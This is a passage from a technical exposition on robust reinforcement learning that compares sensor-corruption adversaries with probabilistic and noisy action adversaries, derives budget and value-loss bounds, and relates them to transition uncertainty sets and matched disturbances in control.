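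These budgets are large compared with those used in training. Tessler and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2 and chose 0.1. A guarantee at 0.1 covers a sensor error only if no action loses more than a tenth of its probability, so an action with probability 0.95 must keep at least 0.855 under every admissible reading. Raising $\alpha$ in training can make the agent perform worse. In pole balancing, their PR agent did worse than an ordinary one, and one of their two explanations is that the adversary was too strong for the task.

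Testing a neural network on some readings gives only a lower estimate of $\alpha^*$, and underestimating $\alpha^*$ is unsafe. A safe estimate requires lower bounds on the action probabilities that hold over all of $B(s)$. Zhang and colleagues used one technique for this, convex relaxation, which replaces the network's non-linear units with simpler outer bounds.

Sometimes the structure of the network alone gives a bound. Many discrete policies compute a score for each action and choose actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the score. If a sensor error changes each score by at most $\eta$, the numerator of each probability is multiplied by at least $e^{-\eta}$ and the denominator by at most $e^{\eta}$. Each action therefore keeps at least a fraction $e^{-2\eta}$ of its probability, so $\alpha=1-e^{-2\eta}$ is enough in every state. For $\eta=0.05$, this is about 0.095.

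The condition on $\alpha$ assumes a memoryless policy. If the agent remembers past readings, a false one can affect its actions many steps later, when the sensor is working again. An action adversary doesn't corrupt the agent's memory in this way. To cover the sensor error, $\alpha$ must account for the difference between the action probabilities under the corrupted and true histories, which can be much larger than the effect of a single false reading.

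### When one action flips

A deterministic policy plays one action with probability 1. Call a state vulnerable if some admissible reading makes the policy choose a different action there. In such a state the probability of the original action falls from 1 to 0, so even one vulnerable state gives $\alpha^*=1$. The PR adversary then controls every action in every state, and the guarantee is no better than the value of the worst policy in the MDP. A state-dependent $\alpha(s)$, equal to 1 in the vulnerable states and 0 elsewhere, restricts the adversary's control to the vulnerable states. It can still be pessimistic in those with more than two actions, because the admissible readings may lead the policy to only some of them.

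If no admissible reading changes any action, then $\alpha^*=0$ and the policy keeps its full nominal value. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, built a policy network for which this is easy to check. They designed the layers so that changing each input by at most $\epsilon$ changes each action score by at most $\epsilon$. The best action's score can then fall by at most $\epsilon$ and the runner-up's can rise by at most $\epsilon$, so the best action stays the same if its lead is more than $2\epsilon$. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and an error of 5/255, the required lead is about 0.04.

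Nie and colleagues train this network to imitate an ordinary one, with an extra term in the loss that favours wide leads. This encourages a sufficient lead in the recorded states but does not ensure it in all others. The robot can check the lead while it runs, even though it sees only the corrupted reading. If the lead at $\hat s$ exceeds $2\epsilon$, the network chooses the same action in every state within $\epsilon$ of $\hat s$, including the true state. Where the lead is too small, the robot could switch to a cautious fallback, but the guarantee would then have to cover the fallback too.

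Without a bound of this kind, performing well under attack doesn't lower the formal budget. Zhang and colleagues trained one Pong agent to keep its chosen action under attack. It scored a perfect 21 under their attacks, but their analysis could not certify any of its actions as safe. Perhaps no reading within the limits would have changed an action, but the engineer would still have to assume $\alpha=1$ to get a guarantee.

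### Continuous actions and their limits

The PR model is a poor fit for continuous actions. If a deterministic controller outputs a throttle of 0.500 and a sensor error changes this to 0.501, the original action now has probability 0, so $\alpha^*=1$. Even with noisy actions, $\alpha^*$ can be large when the sensor error barely changes the action distribution. Suppose the throttle follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the motor clips it to the range from −1 to 1, and the sensor error moves the mean to 0.1. The total variation distance is only 0.08, but the probability of full reverse falls from 2.3% to 1.4%, and matching this drop requires $\alpha\approx0.39$. Without clipping, the ratio of the shifted density to the original goes to 0 for large negative throttles, so $\alpha^*=1$.

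The NR model, in which the executed action is a blend of the agent's and the adversary's, suits small shifts better. Suppose that the policy is deterministic and has a Lipschitz constant $L$, which means that a change in the reading changes the action by at most $L$ times as much. A sensor error of at most $\epsilon$ then shifts the action by at most $L\epsilon$. If the NR adversary could shift every action by $\alpha$ in both directions, $\alpha=L\epsilon$ would be enough. But when the agent commands $b$ on a scale from −1 to 1, the NR adversary can reach only the actions from

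$$(1-\alpha)\,b-\alpha\qquad\text{to}\qquad(1-\alpha)\,b+\alpha$$

This can shift the action up by at most $\alpha(1-b)$ or down by at most $\alpha(1+b)$. At $b=0$ both limits are $\alpha$. Near full throttle, the adversary can slow the motor considerably but can hardly speed it up. The table shows the consequences for $L=2$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, where the sensor error can shift the action by up to 0.1.

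| Command | Reachable through the sensor | Reachable by NR, α = 0.1 | Smallest α that covers the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.62 to 0.82 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 to 1 | 0.755 to 0.955 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.05 |

At a command of 0.95, the sensor error can raise the throttle to 1. The NR adversary can do this only with complete control. An engineer who sets $\alpha=L\epsilon$ would miss sensor errors that slightly increase an already strong command, for instance when a car is near the highest speed at which it can take a bend.

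One solution is to keep the policy's commands between $-c$ and $c$, with $c$ at most $1-L\epsilon$. Then $\alpha=L\epsilon/(1-c)$ is enough. For $c=0.5$ this is 0.2, but half the motor's range goes unused. This restriction may be unnecessary for the many networks that compute an unbounded number $u$ and output $\tanh(u)$, which flattens out towards −1 and 1. If the sensor error changes $u$ by at most $\eta$, the distance to either limit stays at least $e^{-2\eta}$ times what it was, so $\alpha=1-e^{-2\eta}$ covers the error for every command. With $\eta=0.1$ this is about 0.18.

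The engineer can also use a different action adversary, described by Sun and colleagues, which replaces the agent's action with any legal action within a fixed distance. Setting that distance to $L\epsilon$ covers the sensor error everywhere, including at the action limits, because the action that a false reading triggers is always legal. The engineer then needs a guarantee against this adversary, which a guarantee for an NR-MDP does not provide.

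### A policy that ignores its sensor

A policy that is robust to false readings may not be robust to altered actions. If a policy ignores its input, as the coin toss in the corridor does, $D(s)$ has only one element, so no observation adversary can affect the policy, even if $B(s)$ contains every state. But a PR adversary with $\alpha=0.2$ lowers the value of the coin toss from 0.495 to 0.396.

The damage can be far greater when a single mistake is fatal. A robot crosses a narrow bridge in fifty steps and falls if it turns even once. A policy that always goes straight reaches the other side no matter what the sensor shows. If an adversary turns the robot with probability 0.1 at each step, the robot arrives with probability $0.9^{50}$, about 0.5%.

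Training against sensor errors tends to widen this gap because it teaches the policy to act similarly at similar readings. This shrinks $D(s)$, but the PR adversary can still replace any action with probability $\alpha$. Sun and colleagues also warn that an action attacker may ruin an agent that is robust to corrupted states.

A sensor guarantee does cover a PR adversary if, in every state and for every action $a$, the sensor adversary can produce the distribution

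$$(1-\alpha)\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)+\alpha\,\mathbf 1_a$$

where $\mathbf 1_a$ always plays $a$. It may do so with one reading or by randomizing over several. Every distribution available to the PR adversary is an average of these. The two adversaries can reach exactly the same distributions if, in addition, $\alpha$ is at least $\alpha^*$, so that each can imitate the other. Their worst-case values against this policy are then equal.

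This condition is strict, but the corridor robot meets it when its sensor can confuse the two floor cells. The dock-seeking policy drives east at one reading and west at the other, so the observation adversary can trigger either command in each cell. A PR adversary with $\alpha=1$ can do the same, and both reduce the robot's value to 0. The sets differ slightly in the two-action example. In $x$, the sensor error can bring the probability of $a_1$ anywhere from 0.6 to 0.95, while the PR adversary with $\alpha\approx0.368$ can bring it anywhere from 0.6 to 0.97. The extra range only helps the agent, so the worst case in $x$ is the same.

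### From total variation to a loss in value

When $\alpha^*$ is too large to be useful, as with the rarely used brake, the total variation distance may still be small. Theorem 5 of Zhang and colleagues turns it directly into a bound on the loss. For a fixed policy and the strongest observation adversary,

$$\max_{s}\big[V^{\pi}(s)-V^{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)\big]\;\le\;C\,\max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),\qquad C=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|r|$$

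The constant $C$ does not depend on the policy. It is large because a wrong action can leave the agent in a worse state for the rest of the run, and the adversary can interfere again at every later step.

With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $C=2\,(1+9{,}900)=19{,}802$, so a total variation distance of 0.01 gives a bound of 198 on the loss. The agent's return always lies between 0 and 100, so it can never lose more than 100, and the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.005. With $\gamma=0.9$, the constant is 182 and the largest possible loss is 10. In the two-action example where the robot retries after a failure, the distance of 0.35 then gives a bound of 63.7, whereas the actual loss is about 0.04.

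For rewards between 0 and 1, a more direct argument gives a tighter bound. Let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance, and imagine running the agent with and without the false readings. One can draw the actions of the two runs together so that they agree at each step with probability at least $1-\delta$. As long as all actions have agreed, both runs are in the same state and earn the same rewards, and after the first difference the attacked run loses at most 1 per step. Adding up the discounted losses gives

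$$V^{\pi}(s)-V^{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)\;\le\;\frac{\delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)}$$

For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, this is about 50. The bound never exceeds the largest possible loss, and the loss can equal the bound in a task where one wrong action ends all further reward. Any tighter bound therefore has to use more information about the MDP than its discount factor.

Both bounds need adjusting for deterministic policies with continuous actions, because even a tiny shift in the action gives a total variation distance of 1. Zhang and colleagues add normally distributed noise to the action. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the sensor error shifts the action by $d$, they approximate the distance by $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,d/\sigma$ for small shifts. This is twice the total variation distance when that is defined as the largest difference in the probability of any event,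 so it overestimates the distance and the bound still holds. The bound applies to the noisy policy, so the robot has to run that policy for the guarantee to hold.

Zhang and colleagues used Theorem 5 mainly to justify penalizing differences between $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ and $\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)$ during training. On a simulated humanoid robot, the average reward of an ordinary agent dropped from 5,271 to 884 under the strongest of five attacks, while that of an agent trained with the penalty dropped only from 6,624 to 6,074. The penalty helped against these attacks, but neither the experiment nor the theorem guarantees a reward near 6,000 against a stronger attack.

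## Turning an action adversary into a transition uncertainty set

An engineer who has covered a sensor error with an action adversary still has to certify the policy against that adversary. Converting the adversary into a set of transition kernels helps, because robust MDPs have the oldest theory of the three models. The conversion is exact for the PR adversary, and the same set works for every policy. It also works for the NR adversary, but the worst case depends on whether the adversary sees the action that the agent has drawn. Converting uncertain dynamics into an action adversary is much harder, because many errors in the dynamics have effects that no action could produce.

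### Moving the adversary into the floor

Let $r(s,a)$ be the expected reward for executing action $a$ in state $s$, and fix a policy $\bar\pi$ for the adversary. In any PR-MDP, as in the corridor, we can leave the motor alone and build the adversary's interference into the environment:

$$P_{\bar\pi}(s'\mid s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,P(s'\mid s,a)+\alpha\sum_b\bar\pi(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,b)$$

$$r_{\bar\pi}(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,r(s,a)+\alpha\sum_b\bar\pi(b\mid s)\,r(s,b)$$

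The uncertainty set $\mathcal P_\alpha$ consists of all pairs $(P_{\bar\pi},r_{\bar\pi})$, one for each policy $\bar\pi$ the adversary could follow.

Tessler and colleagues prove the equivalence in their appendix. They first rewrite the PR-MDP as a zero-sum Markov game, in which two players act in every state and one player's gain is the other's loss. Their Appendix B.3 then replaces the adversary's action with its consequences: the adversary no longer picks an action that changes the dynamics and the reward, but picks the changed dynamics and reward directly. The proof takes only a few sentences. Written out, it has these steps:

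1. Fix the agent's policy $\pi$ and the adversary's policy $\bar\pi$. In the PR-MDP, the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is $(1-\alpha)P^{\pi}(s'\mid s)+\alpha P^{\bar\pi}(s'\mid s)$.
2. Run $\pi$ in the MDP with kernel $P_{\bar\pi}$ and average over the agent's actions. The part with $\alpha$ does not contain $a$, so averaging leaves it unchanged, and the result is the same expression.
3. The same calculation for $r_{\bar\pi}$ gives the same expected reward in every state. The induced kernel and the rewards agree, so the value of $\pi$ agrees too.
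4. Each adversary policy corresponds to one member of $\mathcal P_\alpha$ and each member to an adversary policy. The lowest value over the adversary's policies therefore equals the lowest value over the set.

Nothing in these steps restricts $\pi$, so the reduction is exact for all policies.

The definition of the PR value restricts the adversary to deterministic policies, while $\mathcal P_\alpha$ also contains the kernels of randomized ones. This doesn't change the worst case, because randomizing doesn't help an adversary against a fixed memoryless policy.

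### Kernel and reward from the same action

In their main text, Tessler and colleagues define the robust MDP with a set of kernels and a set of rewards, and take the minimum over both. Read literally, this would let nature combine the kernel of one adversary policy with the reward of another. The game in their appendix is stricter, because a single action $b$ determines both. As with false readings, the reduction is exact only if the kernel and reward are chosen jointly, and choosing them separately gives a cover.

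Suppose a robot at a fork can turn left, which earns 1 and ends the run, or right, which earns nothing at first but leads to a reward of 1 one step later. With $\gamma=0.9$, turning left is worth 1 and turning right is worth 0.9. If the robot always turns left and $\alpha=0.2$, the PR adversary's worst choice for the robot is to turn right, which gives a value of $0.8\cdot1+0.2\cdot0.9=0.98$. If nature could choose the reward and the transition separately, it would combine the zero reward of a right turn with the ended run of a left turn. The value would then be 0.8, although no action both earns nothing and ends the run.

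Separate choices can also lead a designer to choose the wrong policy. Suppose that one step earlier the robot decides between this fork and a room that gives a reward of 0.9 whatever the robot does there. The fork is better, with a value of 0.98, but with separate choices its value appears to be only 0.8.

The equation for the worst-case value keeps the two together. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, derive it for tasks with a fixed number of steps. In the discounted setting it becomes

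$$V(s)=(1-\alpha)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\min_b Q(s,b),\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

The number $Q(s,b)$ contains both the reward and the future value of the same action $b$, so the minimum cannot mix them.

Many methods for robust MDPs assume known rewards and uncertain transitions, as Grand-Clément does in most of his notes. These methods apply directly when the kernel already determines the reward, as in the corridor. Otherwise the designer can add the most recent reward to the state, which enlarges the state space. Nature's choice of kernel then determines which reward the agent collects on arrival.

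### One set for every policy

The rows for a corrupted sensor depend on $\pi$, but the formula for $P_{\bar\pi}$ contains only the nominal kernel, $\alpha$ and the adversary's policy. This is because the agent's policy doesn't affect the next state when the PR adversary takes over.

A designer can therefore compute $\mathcal P_\alpha$ before training and reuse it after every retraining until the nominal kernel or $\alpha$ changes. The designer must still recalculate the worst-case value, which depends on the policy. If $\alpha$ was chosen to cover a sensor error, the required $\alpha^*$ also depends on the policy, so $\alpha$ can be too small after retraining.

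The adversary chooses $\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ freely in each state, but the same choice applies to every action the agent might intend there. The set $\mathcal P_\alpha$ is therefore s-rectangular but in general not (s,a)-rectangular. Tessler and colleagues call it rectangular without saying which kind.

The distinction turns out to be harmless here. Let nature choose a separate distribution $\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s,a)$ for each action of the agent. This enlarges the set, and enlarging a set can normally lower the worst-case value. But for any estimate of the future values, nature's contribution after action $a$ is

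$$\alpha\sum_b\bar\pi(b\mid s,a)\,Q(s,b)$$

and the action $b$ with the smallest $Q(s,b)$ minimizes this for every $a$. Nature gains nothing from the extra freedom. Both sets lead to the same equation for $V$, so every memoryless policy has the same worst-case value over both, and the optimal value is the same as well. A designer can use an algorithm for (s,a)-rectangular sets without any slack, and an adversary that sees the agent's drawn action before choosing its own does no additional damage.

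If the agent also chooses its best action, the equation becomes

$$V^*(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a Q^*(s,a)+\alpha\min_b Q^*(s,b)$$

Because the two players' choices no longer interact within a step, a PR-MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy and it doesn't matter who moves first, as Tessler and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both prove. The agent picks the action with the highest $Q^*$, as in an ordinary MDP, but $Q^*$ includes the damage the adversary can do later, so the agent may avoid states where one wrong action is fatal.

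The same structure makes the problem efficient to solve. Tessler and colleagues alternate between finding the best policy against the current adversary and improving the adversary by one step, and each round multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$. Liu and colleagues give an algorithm that learns from samples in an undisturbed simulator and takes the adversary's action itself with probability $\alpha$. For small errors, the number of training runs it needs matches the known minimum for ordinary MDPs up to logarithmic factors. They calculate that general algorithms for two-player games exceed that minimum by a factor of the number of actions or the square of the run's length.

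An engineer who already has a guarantee over another set $\mathcal P$ of kernels can also use the finite description of $\mathcal P_\alpha$ to check whether that guarantee covers the PR dynamics. A convex, (s,a)-rectangular $\mathcal P$ covers them if it contains the row $(1-\alpha)P(\cdot\mid s,a)+\alpha P(\cdot\mid s,b)$ for every state $s$ and every pair of actions $a$ and $b$. With 100 states and four actions, that means checking 1,600 rows, and then the rewards. The set for the corridor's slippery floor, where a command succeeds with a probability between 0.7 and 0.95, fails this check for $\alpha=0.2$ because the floor never moves the robot against its command.

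### Blended actions and the order of moves

In an NR-MDP, where the environment receives the blend $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar b$ of the agent's action $a$ and the adversary's $\bar b$, the corresponding kernel is

$$P_{\bar\pi}(s'\mid s,a)=\mathbb E_{\bar b\sim\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[P\big(s'\mid s,(1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar b\big)\big]$$

with the reward averaged in the same way. These kernels do not depend on the agent's policy either, so the NR adversary also has a single transition set that is exact for all policies. The effect of the adversary's choice now depends on what the agent does, however, since a push to the left slows a cart that is accelerating to the right and speeds up one that is accelerating to the left.

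The order of moves therefore matters. In Tessler and colleagues' definition, the agent first fixes its policy, and the adversary then chooses the most damaging response. The adversary knows the probabilities $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ but chooses $\bar b$ without seeing which action the agent has drawn.

Their Proposition 4 shows that the agent may then do better by randomizing. The example has a single state, actions between −1 and 1, and the reward $a^2$, so the agent wants to be as far from zero as possible. If it always plays 1, the adversary plays −1 and the reward is $(1-2\alpha)^2$, as long as $\alpha$ is at most one half. For larger $\alpha$ the adversary can bring the executed action to zero. No deterministic policy does better. But suppose the agent tosses a fair coin between −1 and 1. A push by $\bar b$ helps one outcome as it hurts the other, and the average reward is

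$$\tfrac12\big((1-\alpha)+\alpha\bar b\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(-(1-\alpha)+\alpha\bar b\big)^2=(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2\bar b^2$$

The adversary's best response is $\bar b=0$, which gives the agent a value of $(1-\alpha)^2$. By playing 0, the adversary can prevent any agent from getting more than this, so the coin toss is optimal.

An adversary that sees the drawn action removes this advantage. It chooses −1 when the agent draws 1 and 1 when the agent draws −1, so the reward falls back to $(1-2\alpha)^2$. The table shows the average reward per step for $\alpha=0.1$, with the PR adversary for comparison.

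| Agent's policy | NR, adversary does not see the action | NR, adversary sees the action | PR, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Fair coin between −1 and 1 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

If the adversary sees the action, it can choose separately for each state and action, which gives the (s,a)-rectangular enlargement of the NR set. The enlargement contains the original set but is not equal to it, with a slack of 0.17 for the coin toss. For a deterministic policy the two sets have the same worst case, because the adversary can work out the action from the state.

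This difference matters for a case that Tessler and colleagues use to motivate the NR model, a robot whose mass differs from the design. Suppose a cart is 25% heavier than planned, so each command has only 80% of its intended effect. If $a^2$ is the chance that a command succeeds, the fair coin now succeeds with probability $0.8^2=0.64$, less than the 0.81 guaranteed under the NR model at $\alpha=0.1$. The extra mass opposes whatever the motor does, and the adversary can imitate that only if it sees the action. A random policy is therefore covered for extra mass only under the (s,a)-rectangular version. Tessler and colleagues trained deterministic policies, for which either version works.

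Training against an NR adversary is also harder. Its best action depends on the agent's, so improving the adversary means solving a small game in each state, whereas a PR adversary only has to find the action $b$ that minimizes $Q(s,b)$. Tessler and colleagues use nearly the same training method for both models, but for NR they present it as a heuristic, partly because it searches only deterministic policies.

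A PR guarantee doesn't generally cover an NR adversary of the same strength, or vice versa. With the reward $a^2$, the PR adversary leaves the agent 0.90 and the NR adversary leaves at most 0.81. With the reward $1-a^2$, the agent plays 0 and the PR adversary does more damage, leaving 0.90 where the NR adversary leaves 0.99. Which adversary is worse depends on the shape of $Q$. If $Q(s,\cdot)$, computed from the policy's worst-case PR value, is concave in the action in every state, the PR guarantee covers the NR adversary, because blending two actions is then never worse than playing one of them at random with the same weights.

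### Contamination sets

The robust reinforcement learning literature often uses a transition set that looks much like $\mathcal P_\alpha$. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it as a model in which nature may perturb the transition arbitrarily with a small probability $R$. Formally, this R-contamination set allows for each state and action the distributions

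$$(1-R)\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)+R\,q$$

where $q$ may be any distribution over all states. In the PR set, only a mixture of the rows $P(\cdot\mid s,b)$ can take the place of $q$. With $R=\alpha$, every PR kernel is therefore also a contamination kernel, but most contamination kernels have no counterpart in the PR set.

In the corridor, nature can use a contamination of 0.2 to put the robot straight onto the stairs, without the 10% chance that its wheels slip. The dock-seeking policy's value falls from 0.791 against the PR adversary to $0.72/0.928\approx0.776$. The gap is much larger in a longer corridor. Suppose the robot starts 20 cells from the dock, with the stairs 20 cells behind it, and each command moves it exactly one cell. A PR adversary with $\alpha=0.05$ can occasionally push it back one cell, but the robot still reaches the dock almost certainly. Under a contamination of 0.05, nature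 can move it onto the stairs from any cell, so it reaches the dock with probability $0.95^{20}$, about 36%.

For this reason, *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes a smaller set, in which nature can mix in only neighbouring states. If the neighbours are the states that some action can reach in one step, this set still contains the PR kernels. It equals the PR set in the long corridor, but is slightly larger on the slippery floor because nature can avoid the slip.

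Contamination changes only the transitions, but the PR adversary also changes the reward when the reward depends on the action, so a contamination guarantee may not cover it. Take a task with one state, where action $a_1$ earns 1 per step and $a_2$ earns nothing. Contamination has no effect because there is no other state to move to, and at $\gamma=0.9$ the value of always playing $a_1$ is 10. A PR adversary with $\alpha=0.2$ reduces it to 8. To cover the PR adversary, the contamination guarantee has to use the lower reward $(1-\alpha)r(s,a)+\alpha\min_b r(s,b)$. If the reward depends only on the next state, no correction is necessary.

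Contamination is also a poor substitute for finding a robust policy. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) shows that the best policy for an R-contamination set is the best policy of an ordinary MDP with the discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$, so training against contamination only makes the agent discount future rewards more heavily. This is because whenever nature controls the transition, it moves the agent to the worst state of the whole MDP, which lowers the value by the same amount whatever the agent does.

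Suppose a robot can reach its goal in 50 steps over a narrow bridge or in 60 steps by a safe road. A wrong action on the road only sends it back one step. Any discount factor below 1 favours the shorter route, so optimizing against contamination of any strength selects the bridge. Against a PR adversary with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, however, the bridge has a value of about 0.003 and the road about 0.48. The contamination guarantee for the bridge still holds against this adversary, but the guaranteed value is at most about 0.003.

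The total variation ball of radius $R$ contains every next-state distribution within total variation distance $R$ of the nominal one. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) shows that this ball contains the R-contamination set. A guarantee over the ball therefore also covers the contamination set and the PR kernels inside it. The ball is the more conservative of the two sets, because a larger set can only lower the worst-case value, although the paper calls it less conservative.

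### Errors that no action can produce

So far the translation has run from actions to dynamics. An engineer with an action guarantee who worries about a wrong model of the dynamics needs the reverse, and a simple cart shows where this fails. Its state consists of a position $x$ and a velocity $v$, and its motor accepts a command $u$ between −1 and 1. In each time step,

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+0.1\,v_t,\qquad v_{t+1}=v_t+0.1\,u_t$$

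Suppose the true velocity after a step is 0.02 higher than the model predicts, perhaps because the track slopes. A command that is 0.2 higher would have the same effect, since $0.1\cdot0.2=0.02$. An action adversary that can shift every command by 0.2 therefore covers this error, as long as the shifted command stays within the motor's range. At a command of 0.9, the slope has the same effect as raising the command to 1.1, which the motor cannot execute.

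Now suppose a wheel slips and the position ends up 0.02 further along than predicted. The command doesn't appear in the equation for $x_{t+1}$, so no action error can reproduce the slip in that step, however large $\alpha$ is.

The action does affect the position one step later, through the velocity. Raising the command by 2 in one step and lowering it by 2 in the next moves the cart 0.02 further and leaves its velocity unchanged, which is the same result as the slip after two steps. But a change of 2 spans the motor's full range, from −1 to 1, so an adversary could do this only with complete control of the action, and the cart would still pass through a different state in between.

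Control theory separates the two kinds of error. Engineers there usually describe an uncertain system with disturbances instead of sets of kernels. The two descriptions are interchangeable, since any kernel has the form $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t,w_t)$ with a random disturbance $w_t$, as Polatov and Sabag (2026) recall in *Regret-Optimal Control for Finite-State Systems*. For a linear system the equation is

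$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+d_t$$

where $x$ is now the whole state vector, the matrix $B$ describes how the command enters, and $d$ is the disturbance. The disturbance is matched if some command would have the same effect, that is, if $d$ lies in the range of $B$. Otherwise it is unmatched. *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation* (2022) defines the terms in this way for errors that depend on the state. For the cart, $B$ is the vector $(0,\,0.1)$, so velocity errors are matched and position errors are not.

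Control engineers use the distinction to tell which disturbances a controller can cancel. A matched disturbance has the same effect as an extra command, so the controller can subtract that command once it knows the disturbance. If the disturbance is unmatched, it may be impossible for any control scheme to remove its effect on the state, according to *An Approach to Mismatched Disturbance Rejection Control for Uncontrollable Systems* (2022). The errors that an action adversary can imitate are therefore the ones that an agent could correct if it knew the disturbance, as far as the motor's limits allow.

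The size and frequency of an error also matter. Under a PR adversary, the nominal outcome still occurs with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A cart whose velocity is 0.02 too high in every step never has the nominal outcome, so a PR set contains this small permanent error only at $\alpha=1$. The NR adversary can shift every action, so it can produce the error with modest strength at moderate commands. Like a PR set, a contamination set excludes a permanent slip of 0.02, although it allows a rare jump of the position to any value.

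Extra mass is a matched error for the cart, because a cart that is 25% heavier behaves as if each command were multiplied by 0.8. An NR adversary with $\alpha=0.1$ can change any command $u$ to $0.8u$, so a guarantee against it covers the heavier cart, provided the policy is deterministic and the reward doesn't depend on the command. A cart that is 20% lighter than planned behaves as if each command were multiplied by 1.25. Any command above 0.8 then has an effect outside the motor's normal range, so no NR guarantee covers the lighter cart. Tessler and colleagues relate the NR model to robots that are heavier or lighter than expected, but for this cart the guarantee covers only the heavier case.

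Many robots have fewer motors than ways to move, and *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation* names quadrotors and cars as examples of systems with unmatched errors. Adversarial training can address such errors by letting the adversary act through something other than the agent's motors. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* treats modelling errors as extra forces. In its pole-balancing task, the agent pushes the cart under the pole, while the adversary pushes the pole itself in two dimensions. The adversary may also have what the paper calls "super-powers", such as suddenly changing the friction. This training exposes the agent to disturbances that an action adversary cannot produce.

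In continuous time, the worst cases can be compared directly. *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks*, by Lutter, Mannor and colleagues, derives the most damaging disturbance of limited size for systems in which the action enters linearly. An adversary that can disturb the whole state pushes it against the gradient $\nabla V$, the direction in which the value $V$ falls fastest. An action adversary can use only $B^{\top}\nabla V$, the part of the gradient along the directions in which the motor can push. Suppose the cart has $B=(0,1)$ and the gradient is 3 for position and 4 for velocity. A state adversary of strength $\epsilon$ then lowers the value at a rate of $5\epsilon$, and an action adversary of the same strength lowers it at $4\epsilon$. If the velocity component is zero, as it may be when the cart has to stop at an exact spot, the rates are $3\epsilon$ and 0.

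*Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (2024) treats systems with limits on certain outputs, such as a maximum speed, and requires only that the controller can reproduce the disturbance's effect on those outputs. If the only limit is on the cart's speed, a position error would meet this requirement. That may not be enough for a fixed policy, because a policy that reads the position will react to the error and may then drive the cart too fast.

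Some methods convert unmatched disturbances into matched ones. *A survey of modularized backstepping control design approaches to nonlinear ODE systems* (2023) mentions one that uses an equivalent disturbance at the input. The cart's two opposite commands roughly illustrate how such a conversion can reproduce an effect over time. For a guarantee that depends on the state at every step, the designer would still have to bound the size of the equivalent input and how far the states differ along the way.

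A more direct approach is to split the error. *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation* separates the uncertain part of the dynamics into a matched component, which the controller cancels with part of its input, and an unmatched one, which it handles with a robust method. An engineer can split the error covered by a certificate in the same way. If the cart's model may be wrong by up to 0.01 in position and 0.02 in velocity per step, an action shift of 0.2 accounts for the velocity error, and the transition set for the policy needs to add only the position error. The certificate has to cover both errors at once, because a separate guarantee for each does not cover them together. Lutter and colleagues caution against instead using one adversary large enough for every kind of error, since the resulting policy would be too conservative.

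## When the policy is still being chosen: why no fixed transition set reproduces a corrupted sensor

An action adversary has one transition set that is exact for every policy, so a designer can give that set to a robust MDP solver before training starts. A corrupted sensor has an exact set only once the policy is fixed, and a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues shows that no single set works for every policy. Such a set would have let designers train against sensor errors with the mature theory of robust MDPs.

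### Three states on a ring

The states are $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$. Action $A_1$ stays in the current state, and action $A_2$ moves on round the ring, from $S_1$ to $S_2$ to $S_3$ and back to $S_1$. The agent earns 1 when it leaves $S_1$ and when it stays in $S_2$ or $S_3$, and nothing otherwise. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100. (The transition table printed in the paper has $A_1$ swap $S_2$ and $S_3$. This conflicts with the paper's own rewards and values, which fit the ring described here.)

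With a working sensor, the best policy leaves $S_1$ and then stays put. Its value is 100 from every state. Now suppose an adversary can make the sensor show any state as any other. When the agent is in $S_1$, the adversary shows $S_2$, so the agent stays in $S_1$. When the agent is in $S_2$ or $S_3$, the adversary shows $S_1$, so the agent keeps moving until it returns to $S_1$. It earns nothing along the way or in $S_1$, so the policy's value falls from 100 to 0 from every starting state.

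A policy that ignores its readings is immune to this. The adversary can also force any memoryless policy to behave like one, simply by showing $S_1$ all the time, so that the agent plays $\pi(\cdot\mid S_1)$ everywhere. No memoryless policy can therefore guarantee more, from any state, than the policy that plays $\pi(\cdot\mid S_1)$ at every reading. It is enough to compare the policies that stay with a fixed probability $p$ and move on otherwise. Their values solve three linear equations:

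$$\begin{aligned}V(S_1)&=p\,\gamma V(S_1)+(1-p)\,[1+\gamma V(S_2)]\\V(S_2)&=p\,[1+\gamma V(S_2)]+(1-p)\,\gamma V(S_3)\\V(S_3)&=p\,[1+\gamma V(S_3)]+(1-p)\,\gamma V(S_1)\end{aligned}$$

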